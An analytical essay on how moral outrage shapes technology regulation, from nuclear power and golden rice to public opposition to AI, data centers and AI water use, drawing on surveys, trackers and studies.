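In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a minor scare can become a national one. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A news report gives them one, they talk about it, and their worry is reported in turn. Someone who knows little about the danger may sensibly take the neighbors' alarm as evidence, without realizing that the neighbors did the same. Doubters may keep quiet so as not to seem heartless. Kuran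 and Sunstein added that some activists and companies set off this process on purpose.

One example is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television program *60 Minutes* reported that it could give children cancer. Parents poured away apple juice, schools stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months. Regulators considered it a probable cause of cancer, but many scientists thought the risk to any one child was very small.

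An invented example shows how little the size of an outcry may depend on the danger. Ten parents are uneasy about a phone mast near their school. The first will complain even if nobody else has, the second if one other parent has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up complaining. If the second parent were slightly more cautious and also waited for two others, only the first would complain, even though the mast would be just as dangerous.

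The same pressures can keep people silent about a serious danger, and a cascade can also draw attention to one that experts have neglected. In Sweden, Mehic found that opposition to nuclear power grew in contaminated areas because of people who followed local media closely. They may have been caught up in a cascade, but they probably also knew the most about the local fallout. *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (Sandman, 1991) holds that activists and the media amplify outrage but do not create it.

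### What a wrong target costs

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, huge crowds marched against nuclear power in Germany. Angela Merkel's government, which had recently extended the lives of the country's reactors, decided to close them all. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates what this cost. It uses hourly records and machine learning to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. It concludes that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimates the harm from the additional air pollution.

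The 2019 working paper "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimated that the phase-out caused roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year and cost about $12 billion a year in total. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths due to pollution.

These deaths can be compared with those from possible nuclear accidents. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, one of the ten reactors Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would be destroyed about every 400 years. If each accident killed 20,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Chernobyl, the average would be 50 deaths a year. This leaves out evacuations and abandoned land, but it is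 far below 1,100.

The main weakness of the German estimate is its assumption that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors open. The movement against nuclear power also campaigned for renewable energy, and politicians might have supported renewables less if the reactors had stayed. Germany could also have closed coal plants first, so the deaths resulted from its decision to keep burning coal as well as from its fear of nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to a much larger loss, 318 million years of life, but they warn against taking this figure literally and do not count the accidents that unbuilt reactors might have had.

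The estimates for golden rice are more disputed. Scientists added genes to the plant so that its grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million healthy years of life to a decade of delay. Using a pessimistic forecast of the rice's benefits, and discounting future benefits by 3 percent a year, they estimated that introducing it in 2002 would save 5.57 million healthy years, compared with 4.14 million if it were introduced in 2012.

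Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to put a price on the opposition. If a government suspects that a crop will do harm, it may prefer to wait for more information. In their model, it waits if the harm it fears would cost more than

*N* × (*d* + (1 − *q*) × *h*) ÷ (*d* + *h*).

Here *N* is the net benefit of the rice, which they put at $2.76 billion by valuing a year of healthy life at $500, and *d* is the discount rate of about 0.03. They set *q*, the chance that the fears prove groundless, at 0.5, and *h*, the yearly rate at which that question gets settled, at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. The formula gives about $1.7 billion, and they treated this as a measure of the opponents' power. But they inferred the number from the delay itself, so it would be the same if the rice had been delayed because it wasn't ready.

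Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, argue in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that outrage wasn't what held back Golden Rice. The rice had not done well in the test plots of Philippine breeding institutes, and nobody had yet asked the country's regulator to approve it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Protesters had destroyed one plot out of many. The Philippines had also sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. In 2020 Stone and Glover called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to the university's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

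Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation was one reason the breeding was slow. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so breeders had to cross a single insertion into local varieties instead of altering many varieties at once. They also argued that India, unlike the Philippines, still had no solution in sight. This makes it plausible that regulation caused some delay, but it does not show that the rice would have been in Indian fields by 2002. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* nevertheless used the estimate to blame the opponents.

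Opponents of golden rice are more clearly responsible for the delay since July 2021, when the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for planting. They sued, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. Greenpeace (2024) called the decision "a monumental win" for Filipino farmers, while the country's national science academy complained of unnecessary delay. PhilRice, the government institute responsible for the rice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling.

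### What a death count leaves out

Sandman would object to judging these cases by deaths alone. He argued that people are right to count the features that arouse outrage as part of risk. People may reasonably refuse a small danger that someone imposes on them without asking.

In 2008 researchers fed golden rice to schoolchildren in China to test whether it supplied vitamin A, without telling their parents that it was genetically modified. After Greenpeace publicized the trial in 2012, Chinese authorities dismissed several officials, and in 2015 the journal that had published the results retracted them because of the ethical failings. Wesseler and Zilberman had cited the study as evidence that the rice works. There is no sign that the children were harmed, so counting deaths would not reveal the ethical failings. He Jiankui also misled the parents in his experiment, using a consent form that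 described it as an AIDS vaccine project.

Outrage can also be a sensible response to untrustworthy institutions. Most people cannot test a reactor or a soybean, so they have to decide whether to believe those who can. British ministers had been wrong about the safety of beef, and the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling people near Chernobyl about the accident. Someone who remembered this had some reason to doubt the next official who called a technology safe, even if that official was right.

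Other objections concern who bears the losses. In August 2026, a coalition of 61 organizations in Malaysia opposed a field trial of GM rice, partly because, it argued, the law gives farmers too little compensation if the new rice contaminates their crops (Ng, *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial*, 2026). Farmers whose crops are contaminated could lose buyers even if the rice is safe to eat. In the Philippines, the farmers' network MASIPAG opposes a GM rice with added iron and zinc, partly because it expects corporations to own the seeds and farmers to fall into debt (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026). That objection fits this rice poorly, since two research institutes developed it, one of them Philippine and public.

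Better compensation or an honest consent form would answer some of these objections without a ban. A ban can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Germans living downwind of coal plants did not consent to breathe more smoke so that others could feel safer from reactors. They were less likely to become outraged, because no doctor could tell a family that closing a nuclear plant had caused a particular death.

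## What has outrage done to AI so far?

Google employees staged the first protest that led a major supplier to leave a military AI project. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video, and Google took a contract to help. Its employees found out in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter demanding that the company stay out of the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons.

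Miller expects stigma to work by leading skilled people to refuse to build the technology, and it worked that way at Google. But the Pentagon's Project Maven continued with other contractors. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven software to about $1.3 billion, and in February of that year Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Anger at the police had a similar effect on facial recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law. Researchers had shown two years earlier that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, but that evidence had not stopped the sales. Amazon later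 made its pause indefinite. Congress never passed the law, and police bought from lesser-known companies such as Clearview AI, which had built its database from photos taken off the web.

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, has achieved less. It began in 2013, led partly by veterans of the landmine campaign. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on these weapons and only three voted against. But the main talks in Geneva work by consensus, so any military power can block them, and they have produced no treaty in force. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can steer themselves onto a target after losing contact with the operator.

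### Uneasy about AI, angry about data centers

Many more people are uneasy about AI than have protested against it. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and then stopped rising. Concern is milder than outrage, and people can be concerned about AI and still use it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

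Opinion has moved much faster on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports that most Americans in a 2026 poll would "strongly" oppose one near their home, while the public had been about evenly divided nine months earlier. Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent would oppose one in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. Results vary somewhat by survey, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure.

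Protests over the danger of AI itself have stayed small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI, but it released a new model that same month. Opponents of data centers, by contrast, fill town halls and win votes.

### How many data centers has the opposition stopped?

The most widely quoted count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition comes from Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI firm 10a Labs. Its latest report counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* had counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. The number of opposition groups jumped from 396 to 833 in the first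 quarter but rose by only ten in the second.

These totals combine blocked and delayed projects. The tracker's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed them separately, with $18 billion blocked, or about 28 percent of the total, and $46 billion delayed.

The blocked share has probably grown since then. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. It found at least $260 billion worth in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter. That leaves roughly $130 billion for the first half of the year, when Data Center Watch counted $198 billion as blocked or delayed. If both trackers covered the same projects, about two thirds of that value would have been blocked, but they use different methods, so the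 comparison is rough.

Estimates for a single quarter also differ widely. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure.

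| Period | Tracker or report | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked | Not stated | $18 billion |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Delayed | Not stated | $46 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
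| Third quarter of 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | Not stated | $130 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Johnson (projects), McLaren (value) | Stopped or halted | 16 | $64 billion |

All the dollar figures are uncertain. Heatmap thinks its own is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their expected cost. But developers sometimes apply in several places for a data center they mean to build only once, so a canceled project may never have been a serious plan.

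### Local bans and what they reach

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts more than 300 temporary and permanent local bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them from 2026. By early October, close to 500 towns, cities and counties had imposed bans, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026). That is a little over 1 percent of the nearly 39,000 such local governments in the United States. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters favored tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballot measures in 2026, up to and including the November elections.

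Many of the bans are short or have nothing to stop yet. Memphis rejected an 18-month pause in a tied vote and then passed a 135-day one. Boise banned "mega data centers" when it had no applications to build them. Independence County in Arkansas has a moratorium until 2031 but no specific proposal for a data center, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the bans against individual construction projects, and Tom's Hardware summarized the result in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The areas with bans contained about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The other bans did not cover the project's site, came after the developer had its permit, or would expire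 before they could cause a delay. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to data center investors, but checking each project is a better measure of delay than counting bans.

SemiAnalysis's finding is compatible with Heatmap's $260 billion. Opposition can stop a proposal without a ban, by persuading a council to refuse rezoning or a developer to give up. It works best on early proposals, for data centers that would not have opened for years, while SemiAnalysis looked at data centers much closer to completion.

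State governments could do more. New York has started a one-year pause on large new data centers, though Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found other states hesitant to follow. Maine's legislature passed a pause in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that one town wanted. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause on new connections to the power grid. Texas also has a separate freeze on permits, which the SemiAnalysis audit left out. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American data center construction.

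### What the neighbors are angry about

Most complaints about data centers concern their local effects, including higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of open land. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Lorraine McAvoy, who opposed a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina because she expected local customers to pay for the new infrastructure. The developer withdrew, citing changes to the zoning rules.

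Some of this opposition is moral outrage, particularly where officials signed secrecy agreements with developers or gave them tax breaks. Some is also hostility to AI. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists the threat to jobs among people's reasons. Miquel Vila, who leads Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that both the right and the left now also have ideological arguments against AI. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a huge project in Utah, has blamed Chinese money for the opposition, but experts found little evidence for this and called the opposition organic.

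If people are angry about their electricity bills, a company can satisfy them by paying the bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of the electricity its data centers use and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. If it keeps the promise, its neighbors will be better off, but it will still train the same models. The campaign against nuclear fallout similarly lost support once testing moved underground.

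Data centers also open late for reasons other than protests. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due worldwide in 2026 would be late because of limited power and equipment as well as local opposition. According to Latitude Media, 26 percent of the projects due in 2025 were late. Developers had planned those projects two or three years earlier, when the opposition was much smaller than it is now.

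### Canceled or moved?

A canceled data center slows AI only if nobody builds an equivalent one elsewhere. Counts of cancellations don't show whether anyone does, but individual cases give some idea of what happens next.

In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition, but it said it would look for another site in the area and kept building a very large complex a few miles away in Mount Pleasant. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a data center called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling so that it would not need city water. The protesters got part of what they wanted, but the data center could still be built. Some communities could not even change the plans. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center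 in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it.

Developers within the United States also have many places left to build. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that bans are mostly in urban areas, even though many of the new facilities are going to rural areas. When Google proposed a data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium. The moratorium applies only in Superior, so it doesn't stop the Hermantown project.

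A developer that moves must still find land, get permits and join the queue for power. If opposition keeps spreading, developers will have fewer good sites to move to. Rural residents are organizing too, and Vila says some rural hearings are more heated because people there have no experience of the industry. Data Center Watch now also tracks campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

### Has frontier AI slowed down?

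In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent researchers, but no AI company paused.

The models released since then show no sign of a slowdown. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about four months. Later that month Epoch found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Frontier AI was therefore improving faster than its recent trend in the year when opposition to data centers was strongest.

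This doesn't prove that outrage had no effect, because progress might have been faster without it. The comparison also leaves out any effect of the data centers that developers canceled in 2026, because most of them would have opened later. Barkin and colleagues expect about 34 gigawatts of new capacity in the 20 leading American states in 2027, and roughly three quarters of it is already under construction. They expect 62 gigawatts nationally in 2028, but construction hasn't started on most of it, so protest and regulation could change that year's total much more.

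A rough calculation suggests how large. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If opposition reduces the computing power available for a training run to a fraction *s* of what it would have been, better algorithms make up for the loss in about

8 × log₂(1 ÷ *s*) months.

If the 2.3 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to be late are missing from the 38 gigawatts it expects to come online in 2027, *s* is 0.94 and the formula gives a delay of about three weeks. If a freeze in Texas and bans elsewhere cut computing power in half, *s* would be 0.5 and the delay would be eight months.

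The delay would be shorter if companies kept adding computers at the same time, and longer if the shortage also slowed the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Companies can also protect their most important training runs by cutting back elsewhere, such as by limiting customers' use of existing models. The first effect of a shortage might be higher prices for AI services, with little change in research.

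The supply of chips may limit AI more than the supply of data centers. Fortune reports that the credit rating agency Moody's saw a semiconductor shortage as a more acute near-term problem than local opposition. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, also think the main shortage could move from buildings to chips. If chips are scarce, the industry loses less when a data center is canceled, because the building might have stood partly empty.

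Protesters caused neither of the two interruptions to frontier AI releases in 2026. According to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they came back on July 1. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly on the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Safety concerns best explain why OpenAI shelved the earlier model. Executives who make such decisions may also be thinking of what the public would do to them after a disaster, but that is a guess.

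### Staff and investors

Miller predicted that AI researchers would give in quickly once the public despised their work. Some have left frontier companies, but mostly because of what they saw there. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to new products. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, another frontier company. His move is a kind of displacement, though he may do more for safety there.

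AI companies have also been able to pay for the people they want. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Such pay shows that these researchers are scarce, but competition for the same few experts is enough to explain it without any stigma. Signs of stigma would include fewer applications from good students or researchers hiding where they work, and there is little evidence of either. In June 2026 hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their graduation to protest a speech by Google's chief executive, but AI was only one of their reasons.

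Investors have been even less reluctant. Local opposition has made some sites bad investments, but not the industry as a whole. According to Fortune, the largest and most creditworthy cloud companies have borrowed around $240 billion since September 2025 to pay for data centers. In May 2026 Moody's raised its forecast of six big companies' spending to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations and moratoria but says they are only part of what is happening.

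### Where anger did change AI products

Anger has had clearer effects on particular uses of AI, especially where a company's product harmed someone the public could picture. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and campaigned for a California law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. Later that month, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Anger helped produce both the lawsuit and the threat of regulation, which probably influenced the company as much as the anger itself did.

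Sexual images caused an even faster reaction. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and some children in photographs posted on X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and by mid-January X had restricted the feature. Sexual uses of AI were among Miller's triggers, but there is no sign that this outcry slowed work on AGI. Both countries lifted their blocks within weeks, and xAI kept developing new models.

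Customers can also object to a company's choice of clients, as Google's engineers did in 2018. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest, which led OpenAI to add explicit limits on domestic surveillance within days, but the agreement still went ahead.

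Schools have gone further than most institutions in restricting AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Worries about learning and cheating could explain these decisions without any outrage. The decisions also restrict only what children do with AI at school.

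Users' anger can also pressure companies to keep an AI system available instead of withdrawing it. When OpenAI replaced its older model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were furious at losing a chatbot they had grown attached to. The company brought it back for paying customers within days, which is faster than most critics of AI have won any concession.

### The four points of restraint

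| Point of restraint | What changed | Likeliest causes | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Some data centers died, slipped or moved | Local grievances, limited power and equipment | Training, hiring and investment |
| Possession | Almost nothing | None to explain | Companies kept their frontier models |
| Deployment | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days, and OpenAI shelved one | A government order, and OpenAI's own safety tests | Releases of stronger models by November 2026 |
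| Use | Limits on police facial recognition, chatbots for minors, fake sexual images and AI in schools | Public anger, lawsuits, concern for children | Other suppliers and other uses |

People who fear that AGI could escape human control need restraint in the first two rows, but outrage has so far achieved most in the last row. Opposition to data centers is the exception, because it affects a resource that research needs. That effect is almost accidental, and opponents do not distinguish data centers that will train frontier models from those that will store personal photos.

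Outrage has come closest to making a company give up an AI technology in the case of facial recognition, an older kind of AI. In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's facial recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company had faced years of complaints about privacy and had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit in Illinois. But it kept the underlying software, and three years later it was testing facial recognition again, this time to catch scammers who used celebrities' faces in advertisements.

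## Does outrage make people worse at judging the facts?

Miller conceded in 2023 that outrage tends to erode epistemic integrity, but that could mean several things. Moral conviction might make people indifferent to consequences, so that no evidence about a technology's benefits would change their minds. Anger might lead people to believe falsehoods or pass them on. An angry movement might also punish members who correct its mistakes, so that the mistakes persist. Any of these could happen without the others. Researchers have good evidence about sharing falsehoods, weaker evidence about believing them, and very little about how movements treat members who correct errors.

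### Taboo trade-offs

Most decisions trade some of one good thing for more of another, as when a buyer pays extra for a safer car. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with ordinary ones. Exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as money, is called a taboo trade-off. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of people who refuse to set a dollar value on protecting a wilderness because they believe nobody should put a price on nature.

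In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read about a man who chose to spend $100,000 on saving one child's life instead of improving a hospital, which might have helped many people. Participants still wanted to punish him because he had considered the hospital. Kovacheff and colleagues note that Tetlock assumed participants held a child's life sacred and never measured whether they did.

A campaign against a dangerous technology could benefit from this kind of rigidity. Someone who thinks it is evil to build AGI will not change her mind when a company promises to cure cancer with it. But she would be just as unmoved if researchers found a way to build it safely, and she might condemn a colleague for reading their paper.

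### How many people refuse to weigh the benefits of AI?

Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much of the opposition to AI is of this kind. They first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines moralized AI about as much as they did GM foods and vaccines. Moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

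The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A minority, ranging from 6 to 44 percent, opposed AI outright. Most of these opponents said their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. They also tended to say that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong for everyone. If just over half of the opponents think this way, they make up about 3 to 22 percent of the public. An earlier version of the paper reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, companions and legal tools, but not for the fourth use it studied.

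Finally, the researchers went back to some participants 75 days and 573 days after the surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralized AI more strongly used it less. Use was 42 percent lower for each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in moralization, so if an average participant used AI for 100 answers, someone one standard deviation above average would use it for 58.

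Michael Inzlicht, who co-wrote the paper, draws a stronger conclusion from it than the study supports. The description of his talk in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) states that moralization makes a person ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. The study measured people's moral attitudes but did not change them, so it cannot establish what the attitudes cause. The grading task also measured whether people gave up a benefit, not whether they believed anything false. A vegetarian who turns down a free steak gives up a benefit too, but may know that it tastes good. Saying in a survey that nothing would change one's mind is also easier than refusing a useful product for years.

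Other surveys have found more flexible opinions. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about samples drawn from 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 percent if AI could do the job better and more cheaply than a person. People opposed automation on principle for only a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

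In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) had 589 Americans judge 100 ways of using or treating AI. Five perceived qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable these were: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. This can still be consistent with the finding of Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues that a single general attitude best explained people's answers about different uses. Someone who dislikes AI art more than her neighbors do probably also dislikes AI lawyers more than they do, but she and her neighbors can still agree on which of the two is worse.

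### Is it a mistake to refuse a trade-off?

Suppose a woman opposes letting a machine sentence criminals, even if it would make fewer mistakes than judges do. She accepts the statistics but thinks that anyone sent to prison is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it. Her view may be right or wrong, but it contains no factual error. Oldemburgo de Mello, the study's first author, takes up this objection in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht's introduction, she agrees that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is.

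Ignoring consequences completely is an extreme position, even among philosophers who think some acts are wrong in themselves. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* points out that most such theories still give consequences some weight. A person can believe that lying is wrong in itself and still lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

People get the facts wrong when they deny evidence to protect a principle. Kovacheff and colleagues cite research in which people rejected or reinterpreted scientific findings that conflicted with their moral values. The woman would make this mistake if she insisted that the sentencing machine must be less accurate because she finds it repugnant.

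Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. They might be inventing these reasons to justify a gut feeling. But someone with four reasons to oppose a technology can reasonably keep opposing it after one proves false. Whether she stops using the false reason is more revealing than whether she changes her mind.

### What anger does to sharing and belief

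*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of outrage and false news. It covers more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, which the researchers classified as misinformation or trustworthy news by the quality of their sources. On Twitter, the odds that replies to a post contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for the unreliable sources. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whether their sources were reliable or not.

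Users may have been angry because they knew a story was false. The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) quotes the researchers warning that a platform's algorithm may promote an article even when people are outraged because it is inaccurate.

McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one, 730 people were more willing to share headlines chosen to provoke outrage, and the effect was about the same for true and false ones. In the other, 745 people rated how accurate the headlines were. They could tell true from false, and outrage made no significant difference to how well they did so. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect more than half as large as the gap between their ratings of true and false news.

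On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. The same was true of links that drew love, sadness or surprise, so sharing links without opening them seems to be linked to emotion in general.

Later experiments using different methods found a similar pattern. *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online* (Petrova, 2026) describes three experiments by Haoyang Jiang, Hongbo Yu and colleagues. In one, 116 people rated either their anger, their disgust or their attention before deciding whether to share headlines. Those who rated their anger were much more willing to share news from low-credibility sources, but those who rated their disgust were not. In another, 63 people wrote about a memory that made them extremely angry. They then decided faster and on less evidence, but they could still tell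 true from false. The studies were small, and the participants didn't actually post anything.

Other studies have found that anger impairs judgment. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reviews several, including one in which angrier people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and another in which anger made disinformation seem more scientifically convincing. But *Emotions in misinformation studies* reports an Austrian survey about Covid-19 in which people who felt stronger emotions before reading the news were no worse at recognizing false items.

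Outrage can help falsehoods spread even if it doesn't impair anyone's judgment. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 posts are false, and that 60 percent of the false posts and 40 percent of the true ones provoke outrage. If posts that provoke outrage get two shares each and the rest get one, the false posts get 160 shares and the true ones get 1,260. False posts then make up about 11 percent of all shares, compared with 10 percent if outrage had no effect on sharing, but the number of times they are shared rises by 60 percent.

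Moral conviction also affects which news stories people share. In the experiments in *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, people preferred to share news that favored their own side, and the preference was stronger on issues they saw as moral, even after the researchers accounted for how extreme their opinions were. Someone who shared only true stories could still give friends a badly distorted picture by choosing stories that favored one side.

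### How much water does AI use?

Both sides in the dispute over data centers have made checkable claims about water use, measured in liters. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, and many of the power plants that supply them evaporate water too.

In 2023 Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues estimated that ChatGPT used about half a liter of water to answer 20 to 50 questions. In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren's university, reported that having GPT-4 write a 100-word email used 519 milliliters of water, slightly more than a bottle. Opponents of AI widely repeated the bottle comparison.

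AI companies later published much lower figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about a third of a milliliter of water, but he did not explain the calculation. That August, Google published a detailed paper that put the median text prompt to its Gemini system at 0.26 milliliters, or about five drops. Ren objected that Google had counted only the water its data centers used and left out the water used by power plants.

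Ren was right about the omission, but correcting it still leaves a typical prompt's water use far below the bottle in the earlier estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating electricity for American data centers consumed about 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, or roughly 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Google estimated that its median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. At the laboratory's rate, that adds about 1.1 milliliters of water, bringing the total to about 1.3. Half a liter would therefore cover more than 350 prompts. An email takes more computing than a typical prompt, and models had become more efficient since 2024, so the earlier estimates may have been closer to the truth when they appeared.

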